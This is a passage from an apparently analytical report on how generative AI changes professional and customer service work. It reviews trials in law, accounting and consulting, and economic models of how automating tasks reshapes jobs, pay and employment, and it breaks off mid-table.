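Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the best-known study of this kind, also tested an assistant that left the reply to a person. It looked at technical support for business customers, where conversations are longer and more complex than on Taobao. The main result, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was that agents resolved about 14% more issues per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the study followed 5,179 agents and found large benefits for newer and less skilled workers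 but little for the most skilled. Ni and colleagues add that average customer satisfaction hardly changed. A firm can't use the 14% to predict what happens when the machine answers alone, because a person handled every conversation in the study.

### How far customer service resembles professional advice

A Taobao worker who handles a refund applies known rules to a few facts about the customer, follows a written procedure and passes on cases it doesn't cover. A junior accountant handles a question about a filing deadline in much the same way. The findings on handovers probably apply to such queries too, since a client who has spent ten minutes arguing with a bot about a tax penalty is unlikely to be less frustrated than a shopper in the same position.

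The findings on quality apply less well to professional services. A shopper soon knows whether the refund has arrived, so a second contact within a week is a reasonable sign of failure. The sole trader may not learn that the answer she got was wrong until the tax authority writes to her a year later, and she might give the chat five stars in the meantime. A professional firm is also usually answerable for its advice, so an error that a shop could settle with a refund could lead to a claim against the firm.

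In a pilot of four to six weeks at six Citizens Advice offices, supervisors approved 80% of the answers that Caddy gave advisers, and response times fell from ten minutes to four. Stanford Law School treats approval as proof that an answer was correct, but a busy supervisor can approve a mistake. Clients always speak to a person, not to Caddy. Citizens Advice hoped to build a bank of fully checked answers that could go out without further review, and possibly a chatbot for clients. It would then move from assisting advisers to automating the simplest queries.

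An evaluation summarised by Digital Government Hub combined a randomised trial of a chatbot for public benefits caseworkers with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. A practice might therefore want its software to help with hard queries as well as answer easy ones. But caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time, so a firm can't assume a gain from a short trial will last.

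### Help desks that have automated queries

AskHR, IBM's human resources assistant, is one of the longest-running examples. IBM says that it performs about 80 kinds of task, such as issuing employment letters and recording holiday requests, and that support tickets have fallen by 75% since 2016. It also says AskHR contributed to a 40% cut in the human resources team's operating costs over four years. IBM sells the underlying software, so these figures also serve as advertising. The fall in tickets also began well before modern language models.

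Although IBM's human resources department has fewer tickets, its head, Nickle LaMoreaux, says in HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO* that she needs more entry-level staff than before AskHR. These staff train to answer complex questions or talk to employees who have had a bad experience.

Better software at the front desk can even send more work to people. *Replacing Rule-Based Bots with AI Agents* (K R, Kausikan and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that replaced its scripted chatbot with an AI agent. Over the next seven months, more cases reached human staff than in a comparable earlier period, and more of them involved troubleshooting. The findings are early, and customer growth could also explain the increase, but the shift towards harder cases fits the example of the invented desk.

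In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Fortune, 2024). The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality", and he promised to invest in human support. According to Fortune (2025), Klarna still did not replace employees who left, except in customer service, where it hired freelance agents.

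Commonwealth Bank of Australia completely reversed its decision to cut 45 customer service jobs. In June 2025 it introduced a voice bot that asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The next month it announced that the jobs were redundant. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

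On August 21 the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. In a statement quoted by the Cootamundra Herald, it said that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The union says managers admitted they had not allowed for several months of rising calls. Calls may have risen because the bot was sending callers back to staff, or because customers had more reasons to ring. Either way, the bank had announced the cuts within about two months of switching the bot on.

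## Measured effects on the speed and quality of professional work

The clearest evidence on how AI affects the speed and quality of professional work, such as law and accounting, comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI for which task. The main legal trials used students, so their results mostly apply to beginners. Studies of real firms cover experienced staff and real clients, but firms usually choose whether to use AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused the differences these studies find.

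### Legal drafting

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz reported the first randomised trial of using a language model to assist with legal analysis. In summer 2023 they trained 60 students at the University of Minnesota for several hours and gave them four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. They randomly assigned which tasks each student did with GPT-4, and the graders didn't know who had used it.

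| Task | Change in grade (four-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, which opens a lawsuit | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 improved quality most on the contract, but even that gain was smaller than the step from a B to a B+. The effect on speed was much clearer. A contract that took an hour without GPT-4 took about 41 minutes with it.

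Choi and colleagues think lawyers would almost certainly save at least this much time, because they would have specialised tools, more practice and better models. But lawyers have to confirm every case a draft cites, whereas a student with an invented client can hand it in after a quick read. If the checking takes long enough, lawyers could save less time than the students.

The students may also have used GPT-4 less effectively than they could have. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2025), a study of exam questions, found that GPT-4 working alone with the best prompts outperformed the average student who had access to it. With basic prompts, GPT-4 alone performed at the level of a mediocre student.

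*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested newer tools and found improvements in quality as well as speed. The participants were 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each did six tasks: two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI, from the legal technology company vLex, retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them.

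LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports the working paper's results. On four of the six tasks, quality rose by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent. On five tasks, o1-preview cut the time by 12% to 28% and Vincent by 14% to 37%. Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

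Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement. Schwarcz and colleagues found that the quality gains were concentrated in litigation, but in the 2023 trial quality had improved most on the contract. Each trial included only one contract, so it's too early to say that AI helps less with contracts than with litigation.

Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, meaning invented cases or facts, compared with 3 for work done with Vincent. Students who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Both tools' counts are low for roughly 250 assignments per tool, but one invented case can do a lot of damage in court.

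The published version of the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks. These figures appear to combine speed with quality, because even a 37% cut in time raises output per hour by only 59%. A 130% gain therefore probably doesn't mean more than twice as many documents an hour. According to the funding statement, two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, while OpenAI and vLex supplied free access but no money. Both tools date from 2024, so current models may do better.

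### Legal review and short answers

Researchers can count errors in a review of court files because it has an answer key, whereas grading a draft depends partly on taste. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant the researchers built for debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responds. Before the court can rule for the creditor, someone has to check that the filings meet the legal requirements, for instance that the creditor sued in time. The assistant gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the passages that support it.

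In a trial with 66 law students, those with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Gains were largest on requirements that involved a long search through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. Worledge and colleagues believe this may be the first trial of AI-assisted legal work to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy.

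The students had more time and resources than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case. The assistant might help a hurried attorney more than it helped the students, or the attorney might accept its recommendations without opening the highlighted passages. Unaided review also misses defects. In 188 cases that the court had already decided for the creditor, the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

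The time saved also depends on the kind of help. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured drop in quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A reader can check a highlighted sentence immediately but may have to reread the whole document to check a summary.

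Lawyers also answer a lot of short questions. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 American professors of contract law to write questions like those students bring to office hours, and selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Two Google tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could also consult the course textbook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons of paired answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student.

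Judges comparing an AI answer with a professor's chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. All 16 judges preferred AI overall, though the best professor did about as well as the two AI tools. The judges flagged 3.53% of AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. AI did nearly as well on hypothetical cases, which required applying the law to new facts, as on questions that mainly tested memory.

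However, Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to write for no more than about three minutes and to do no research. These conditions are closer to a partner answering a junior's question in the corridor than to one preparing a written opinion for a client. Longer answers also won more often, although the researchers kept the models' answers to the professors' usual length and found that style explained only part of the preference. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part.

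The professors judged models from August 2025. Salinas and colleagues later used a language model to judge newer ones, after checking that its judgments matched the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor's did. This judge ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI model above the professors' average.

Practising lawyers were much less satisfied with NotebookLM. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, put 100 queries to it and found problems in 66% of the answers. Some answers contained invented material, left out important points or missed the legal context. The defenders looked for anything wrong with an answer, whereas the professors picked the better of two, so an answer the professors preferred to a colleague's three-minute reply could still contain a mistake that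 would matter in court.

Most of the other evidence from practising lawyers consists of their impressions. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) describes a field study in which Chien and Kim gave legal aid professionals AI tools for a month. Of the participants, 90% reported higher productivity and 75% intended to keep using AI. People who like a tool may overestimate how much time it saves, so these answers are better evidence that participants liked the tools than that the tools worked well.

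### Bookkeeping and monthly accounts

The main study in accounting, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), examines accountants doing their normal jobs. It combines a survey of 277 accountants with hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized client firms. (Jung Ho Choi of Stanford is not the Jonathan Choi of the legal trials.) A company that sells AI-based accounting software supplied the transactions. The survey and the company's field data support different findings, and both leave room for other explanations.

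| Difference for AI users | Source | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Support 55% more clients per week | Survey | Busy accountants may be quicker to adopt AI |
| Report 21% more billable hours | Survey | The same |
| Spend 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry | Survey | People with less data entry may have more time to try new tools |
| Close the monthly books 7.5 days sooner | Field data | Well-run firms may adopt AI first |
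| Use 12% more accounts to classify transactions | Field data | Firms that want detailed records may adopt AI first |

AI users supported 55% more clients per week, but CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* notes that there was no significant difference in the number of unique clients. Suppose two accountants each have 30 clients. In a typical week, one works on 10 of them and the other, who uses AI, works on 15 or 16. The firm has no more clients to bill as a result. Those clients may get faster answers, or the accountant may spread the same work over more visits to each file. The survey covered only three consecutive workweeks, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*, so it can't show whether AI users take on more clients over a year.

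The time moved out of data entry amounts to about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. A quotation in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) shows that this shift applies to extensive users of AI, who reported spending more time on client communication and quality checks. But only about 10% of the accountants in the sample used AI daily, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. If "extensive" means daily, the comparison rests on fewer than 30 people. Nearly everyone in the survey was also already a customer of the software company, and so probably more open to new tools than the average accountant.

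The field data don't rely on memory, because the software records what happened. Firms took about three weeks on average to close their books after the end of a month, and firms with AI took about two. The number of accounts measures how detailed the books are, but not whether they are correct. An accountant who splits "payroll" into wages, bonuses and benefits makes the records more informative if each payment is under the right heading.

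Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms chose to use AI, and they planned an experiment with about 300 accountants to address this. In a small pilot, accountants randomly given AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This makes it more likely that AI caused some of the difference in the field data, at least for categorising transactions. The pilot provides little evidence about advice, because accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping and had hardly applied them to audit, tax strategy or valuation, as Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*.

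### Consulting and central banking

The best-known trial with practising professionals took place in 2023 at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4, as they developed new product ideas, a task that took creativity, analysis and persuasive writing. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality.

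These gains come from tasks GPT-4 could do well, so they don't measure the effect on an average week at a consultancy, which also includes interviews, meetings and work with a client's confidential data. The exercise was separate from the consultants' real projects, so no client could object to a recommendation.

Newer models can probably do much more consulting work than earlier ones, since scores on the APEX-Agents test rose steeply during 2026. But the models take that test without human help, so the scores don't measure how many hours a consultant would save. The two legal trials are better evidence of how newer models change a person's work. Quality barely changed when people used GPT-4 but clearly improved when they used o1-preview.

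Central bank staff do similar work, such as reading reports, analysing data and writing recommendations. *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI* (Marsal and Perkowski, 2025) describes a field experiment at the National Bank of Slovakia that tested the economists' distinction between routine and non-routine tasks. Randomly chosen employees received AI and then did workplace tasks of both kinds. Most participants worked better and faster with AI, and it helped more with non-routine tasks. An earlier summary, *Generative AI as Routine-Biased Technical Change?* (Maršal, 2025), described the difference between the two kinds of task as substantial.

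This is consistent with routine queries being highly exposed, because reading a client's muddled email about a deadline is non-routine work by economists' definition.

Employees in routine jobs nevertheless improved more than their colleagues, perhaps because they had less practice at the non-routine tasks in the experiment. At the tax practice, AI might help the administrator a great deal when she writes to a client, but she might spend most of her day entering data, where it helps less. The practice could get more from the software by giving her more letters to write. Marsal and Perkowski simulated such changes across the bank and estimated that output could rise by 7.3%. A real reorganisation would also need training, and some staff might not want the new tasks.

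*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports mixed results from a small trial at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff using AI did a task based on complex documents 17% better and 34% faster, but saw no such gains on a data task.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

Beginners gained more in most of these trials, but not in Choi and Xie's study of working accountants.

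| Study | Weaker or less experienced people | Stronger or more experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 legal trial | Larger quality gains where AI helped most | Smaller quality gains, similar time savings |
| BCG | Performance up about 43% | Performance up about 17% |
| Marsal and Perkowski | Gained most in quality | Gained most in efficiency |
| Choi and Xie | Smaller gains | Larger gains |

Cruces and colleagues tested how an AI assistant affects the work of people with different education levels. In late 2025 they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by analysing several documents, diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored half a standard deviation higher than the less educated group. When both groups had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap shrank by about three quarters. The more educated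 participants still wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better.

That task, like most of the trial tasks in which beginners gained more, came with everything the participants needed. The model could supply the structure, wording and general knowledge that beginners lacked and experts already had. Beginners also gained more in the customer support experiments, where agents deal with many similar problems.

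The software used by the accountants in Choi and Xie's study attaches a confidence score to each suggestion. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones more often accepted uncertain suggestions. Experienced accountants were also more selective about which tasks they used AI for, using it more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which record income or costs before any money changes hands.

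According to Cruces and colleagues, an AI assistant that gave business advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs in a field experiment had no clear average effect on their revenue or profit, but those who were already doing well gained and those who were doing badly lost. Unlike a student with a set assignment, an entrepreneur has to choose which problem to work on and judge which advice suits the business.

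A junior at a tax practice might gain most from an AI model when drafting a standard letter from a complete file. A partner would probably gain more than the junior when advising a client who has worked in two countries, because she knows which facts are missing and would notice if the model applied the wrong treaty.

### From a faster task to a finished engagement

An engagement is the whole piece of work a client pays for, such as a lawsuit, an audit or a tax dispute. Suppose the tax practice takes on the builder's dispute over his deduction. The hours and delays in this example are invented.

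| Step | Hours of work | Wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tax authority's letter and look up the rule | 3 | None |
| Ask the builder for his records | 1 | 10 days |
| Draft the reply | 4 | None |
| Have the partner review it | 1 | 30 days |
| Negotiate with the tax officer | 3 | None |

AI cuts the time for reading and drafting by 30%, close to the best results in the legal trials. This saves 2.1 of the 12 hours, or about 18%. If the partner needs an extra half hour to check the draft, the saving drops to 13%. Either way, the builder hardly notices, because he still waits 40 days for other people to respond and gets his result only a few hours sooner.

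The monthly close in Choi and Xie's field data depends less on other people than a tax dispute or a lawsuit does. Much of the work is classifying transactions already in the software, and the accountant can do a lot of it without waiting for anyone else. If AI speeds up this classification, the books can close earlier.

Long engagements also require models to do more than single tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in an October 2026 benchmark of legal agents run by Vals AI, a company that tests models. If a model gets most of a contract review right but misses one clause, a lawyer may have to go through the whole contract to find it.

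Faster drafting can even create more work. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter on the effects of AI, distinguishes legal outputs, such as documents, from the outcomes clients want. A company that wants to settle a dispute may be no closer to a settlement if both sides use the time they save to write longer letters. Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases, which would leave courts with more papers to review even if each review took less time.

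Across the wider workforce, AI saves less time on common professional tasks than on some specialised ones. In a European Central Bank survey covered in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), people who used AI to write or fix code reported saving almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers used it for this. Research and writing were among the most common uses but saved much less time.

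The time AI saves may not reduce working hours. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* describes a study that found no significant effect of chatbots on recorded hours in any occupation. Most employees used the time they saved for other tasks, and in many cases AI had created new tasks.

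## How removing tasks changes the job that remains

When software takes over some of a worker's tasks, the remaining job may pay more or less, or become harder or easier to enter. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. She might spend the time on her clients' aims and strategy and win more work, or her firm might need fewer lawyers. An average exposure score doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

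Economists have proposed three mechanisms by which removing tasks might change the job that remains. The expertise mechanism depends on whether software takes over the easy tasks or the hard ones. The bottleneck mechanism depends on how much better people do the remaining tasks when they have more time for them. The bundle mechanism depends on how much it costs a firm to separate the automated tasks from the rest of the job.

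### Expertise

As computers took over routine tasks from accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980, pay moved in opposite directions for the two occupations, and so did employment. Autor and Thompson estimate these changes for the United States in *Expertise*, adjusting hourly pay for inflation.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
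| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers mostly took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that require training to solve. Inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding tasks, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Expertise raises pay because few people have it, but it also excludes those who don't. Removing easy tasks should therefore raise pay and reduce the number of people who qualify for the job, while removing expert tasks should lower pay and let more people qualify.

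The formal model ranks tasks and workers on one scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise e can do only the tasks that require e or less. Each worker has to do all the tasks in the job that machines don't do, so entering an occupation requires enough expertise for its hardest remaining task. Every job also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do but machines cannot.

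Here φ is the expertise that an occupation's hardest task originally required, and I is the level automation has reached, so machines do every expert task up to I.

- While I is below φ, only workers with e ≥ φ can do the job. As I rises, machines do more of their simpler tasks, so the workers produce more and their pay goes up.
- When I reaches φ, only generic tasks remain. Pay drops at once to the level of other jobs that require no expertise, and employment jumps as new people enter.

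Suppose a junior's hardest task at the hypothetical tax practice has a φ of 0.6. As automation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the junior earns more. At 0.6 the software can do that task too, and the junior is suddenly worse off because the practice can hire almost anyone for the work that is left. The earlier pay rise depends on the assumption that when the price of the work falls, customers buy enough more of it for the occupation's revenue to grow.

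The clerks fit this model less well than the table suggests. In the model, employment in an occupation that keeps its expert tasks stays constant and declines only relative to occupations that have lost theirs, but the number of accounting clerks fell by 31%. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that computers may have made clerks so productive that employers needed fewer of them. The model also bases pay on a job's hardest task, while the data measure the average difficulty of all its tasks. Removing easy tasks raises that average even if the hardest task, and so the entry requirement, stays the same.

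To test the idea beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in task descriptions to measure the expertise involved in thousands of tasks. Specialists tend to use words that are rare in ordinary English and that appear mostly in one field. "Luminance", for example, appears about once in ten million words, almost a thousand times less often than "color". The method underrates some tasks, such as a physicist's task of devising procedures for testing materials, because their descriptions use common words. Without a correction, it would also count "mop" as an expert word.

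They then compared government task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost, kept or gained. Pay rose, relative to other occupations, where easy tasks disappeared or expert tasks were added, and fell where expert tasks disappeared or easy tasks were added. Employment moved in the opposite direction to pay. They also used the 1977 descriptions alone to calculate how each job's average expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished. This calculation predicted the later changes in expertise, pay and employment, which makes it less likely that changes in pay drove the changes in tasks.

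The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them, regardless of how difficult the tasks were. Losing easy tasks reduces employment through both effects. When a job loses expert tasks, the effects conflict, because more people qualify for the job but there is less of it to do. The number of inventory clerks tripled or nearly tripled, but another occupation that lost its expert tasks could still shrink.

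A single scale of expertise also hides differences between people in the same job. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) give each worker a separate skill level for each kind of task. They assume that when a machine takes over one task, the worker's time shifts to the others in proportion to the time each already took. If software took over the tax accountant's emails, returns would rise from 35% of the week to 58% and negotiation from 25% to 42%. An accountant who negotiates well would gain from this, while one whose strength was writing quick, clear emails would lose.

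Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from a long-running US survey of people's jobs and pay, and projected the effects of language models. In their projection, the people who are best at processing information leave highly exposed office jobs and take large pay cuts. People who are good with customers or at coordinating work stay and earn more. Newcomers gain the most, having previously avoided these jobs because they were poor at the tasks that machines now do. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people hold the jobs.

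This is a projection, and it holds the prices of each occupation's output fixed. Freund and Mann have since built a version for the whole economy. The projection is still a reason for caution about the 39% rise in accounting clerks' pay as an occupation. Few people who were clerks in 1980 can still have been clerks in 2018, so the rise doesn't mean that the original clerks gained.

### Bottlenecks

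Some work is only as good as its weakest part. A well-argued reply to the tax authority is useless if it relies on the wrong year's figures. The economist Michael Kremer called this O-ring production in 1993, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. In the model, the quality of the whole job is found by multiplying together the quality of each task, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

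Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has three units of time, and the quality of each task equals the time spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities, so a worker who works alone and gives each task one unit produces 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality m.

| Tasks automated | Time for each remaining task | Output | The last step pays if m is above |
|---|---|---|---|
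| None | 1 | 1 | – |
| One | 1.5 | m × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25m | 0.44 |
| Two | 3 | m × m × 3 = 3m² | 0.75 |
| Three | – | m³ | 3 |

A machine with a quality of 0.5 does its task half as well as the worker did, but using it raises output from 1 to 1.125, because the worker can spend the freed time doing the other two tasks better. Automating a second task requires a better machine, since the time it frees can improve only one remaining task. In general, with T units of time and n tasks still done by hand, automating one more raises output if the machine's quality exceeds T(n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ / nⁿ.

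To replace the worker entirely, a machine would need to be three times as good at the last task as the worker originally was, because the worker would by then be spending all three units of time on it. That threshold is based only on output. A firm that automates the last task also saves the worker's whole wage, so it might accept a machine well below the threshold.

As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, the qualities of the tasks in the example are multiplied together and the total time is fixed, but the rule that quality equals time is a simplification. The firm in the example can also automate one task at a time as machines improve, whereas Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if the machines improve smoothly. Adding a price for the machines can produce this result. Suppose each machine has a quality of 2 and costs as much as 4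 units of output. One machine raises output from 1 to 4.5, a gain of 3.5, which is less than its cost. Two machines raise output to 12, a gain of 11 for a cost of 8.

Partial automation can also raise workers' income, because a good machine makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb argue that, for the same reason, exposure indices, which add up tasks one by one, overstate job loss when tasks depend on each other. In one example, automating a third of the tasks with a machine of quality 0.8 raises output per worker by 80%.

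How far this applies to professional work depends on whether extra time improves quality. It probably does for the siblings who want to divide their company, since the partner could talk to each of them for longer and test more options. Extra time hardly helps with a question about a filing deadline, which has one right answer. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the first machine would need a quality of 0.67 and the second 0.87. If extra time made no difference, every machine would have to be as good as the worker.

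The protection also ends if machines become able to do everything. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) models the whole economy with and without tasks that require people. As long as some tasks require people, the value of an extra hour of their work grows in line with total output, however much computing power there is. Once machines can do every task, an hour of human work is worth only the computing it saves. People could still work, but whether they did would make little difference to anyone else.

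### Weak and strong bundles

So far we have assumed that a firm can give any task to a machine and leave the rest to the worker. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) examine what is lost when tasks are separated. In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of them within the existing job, or do that task alone and leave the person with the other.

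In a weak bundle, the tasks are easy to separate, so AI takes over one and the job narrows. Employment may not fall straight away, since cheaper work may attract more customers, but it falls once demand stops growing enough to make up for the narrower job. In a strong bundle, giving one task to someone or something else harms the rest of the work. AI then makes the person better at the job without replacing them, and they keep more of the revenue.

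In a rough example, a junior takes 30 minutes to prepare a simple tax return and 30 minutes to explain it to the client. With AI's help, preparation takes 12 minutes, so the whole job takes 42. If the AI prepares the return alone, the junior has to study it before talking to the client. This saves time only if studying the return takes less than 12 minutes. It might take two minutes for a client with one salary. For a client with three properties and a foreign pension, it might take half an hour, and the junior would do better to prepare the return with the AI's help.

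Garicano named several things that can hold tasks together in a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

- Some actions have to happen together. A partner in a meeting with a tax officer needs the figures, the law and the client's limits at the same moment.
- Knowledge from one task helps with another. A junior who has prepared a return knows which question to ask the client.
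- The firm may be able to measure only the joint result. If a return is wrong, the practice may not be able to tell whether the fault lay in collecting the records or in using them, so it makes one person responsible for both.

Legal responsibility can have the same effect. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes radiologists, who read scans but also talk to patients, consult surgeons and sign the diagnosis. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Radiology is now one of the best-paid medical specialties and one of the hardest to fill.

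Autor and Thompson give the everyday example of a professional who files her own travel expenses. This work is not a separate occupation because only the traveller knows why she spent the money.

People may also keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because practising one task makes them better at related ones, according to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore changes output very little, since workers still do some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks brings a larger gain because nobody needs the practice any more.

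Bundles can weaken over time. Firms keep tasks together mainly to avoid the cost of coordinating people, and Coy points out that coordinating with an AI system costs almost nothing. As this cost falls, AI can take over a job piece by piece. If it takes the tasks that required expertise, more people can do the remaining work and pay falls, as in Autor and Thompson's model. Variety alone doesn't protect a job. A receptionist handles varied requests all day, but Garicano thinks a kiosk could still replace many receptionists because few of those requests are difficult.

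The theory's main weakness is that a firm may not know how strong a bundle is until it tries to split it. Radiology looks like a strong bundle in hindsight, but to know that in 2016, someone would have had to measure the cost of separating reading a scan from discussing it. Garicano said in the talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive, but he expects the survivors to combine high cognitive and social skills.

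### How firms recombine the remaining tasks

Firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs after automation. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so giving an expert simple tasks as well wastes expensive time. But if the firm gives those tasks to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what has already happened. Firms choose boundaries that balance the wasted time against this extra work.

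Suppose the partner's time costs $150 an hour and a junior's costs $50. Either of them can prepare a complicated return in two hours. If the junior prepares it, the partner needs half an hour to understand the file before advising the client.

| | Partner does everything | Junior prepares, partner advises |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation takes 2 hours | 2 × $150 = $300 | 2 × $50 + ½ × $150 = $175 |
| AI cuts preparation to 15 minutes | ¼ × $150 = $37.50 | ¼ × $50 + ½ × $150 = $87.50 |

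Before AI, the practice saves $125 by giving the task to a junior. Afterwards, it saves $50 by having the partner run the software herself. The partner takes over a task that a machine mostly does, and the junior loses it even though the junior's hour is still cheaper. Similarly, in Gans's model, a strong bundle can protect the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears.

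The result reverses if AI also makes files easier to hand over. If a good summary lets the partner understand the junior's file in six minutes, the split costs $27.50 and the junior keeps the work. Gans finds that AI that only reduces the information lost in handovers can change how tasks are divided into jobs without automating any of them.

The design of the software also affects how the remaining job changes. If the software has a standard interface, so that anyone can give it work and collect the result, automation tends to split the job around it. Accounting software that imports every client's bank data in the same format is an example. If using the software requires knowing the case, as with a chatbot that needs a long explanation of a family's affairs, the job of the person who knows the case can widen to include more tasks.

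Researchers who keep job descriptions fixed can miss these changes. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans points out that a skill that had no effect on pay before AI can come to determine it, while the skill that used to determine pay stops mattering. *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital could have one clinician both talk to other doctors and oversee the AI, which rewards people who can do both, or it could give the oversight to a specialist, which rewards people who are very good at one of these tasks.

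### Chains of automated steps

Whether AI takes over a task can depend on the tasks before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let AI pass its result straight to the next step. A chain is a run of AI steps with one human check at the end. A longer chain still needs only one check, but it is more likely to contain a mistake.

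Suppose a junior has to extract figures from a client's papers, sort them into categories and draft a schedule. AI gets each step right 90% of the time. A check takes 10 minutes and catches any mistake, and the AI starts again if there is one. The junior could sort the figures by hand in 5 minutes.

| Arrangement | Junior's average time |
|---|---|
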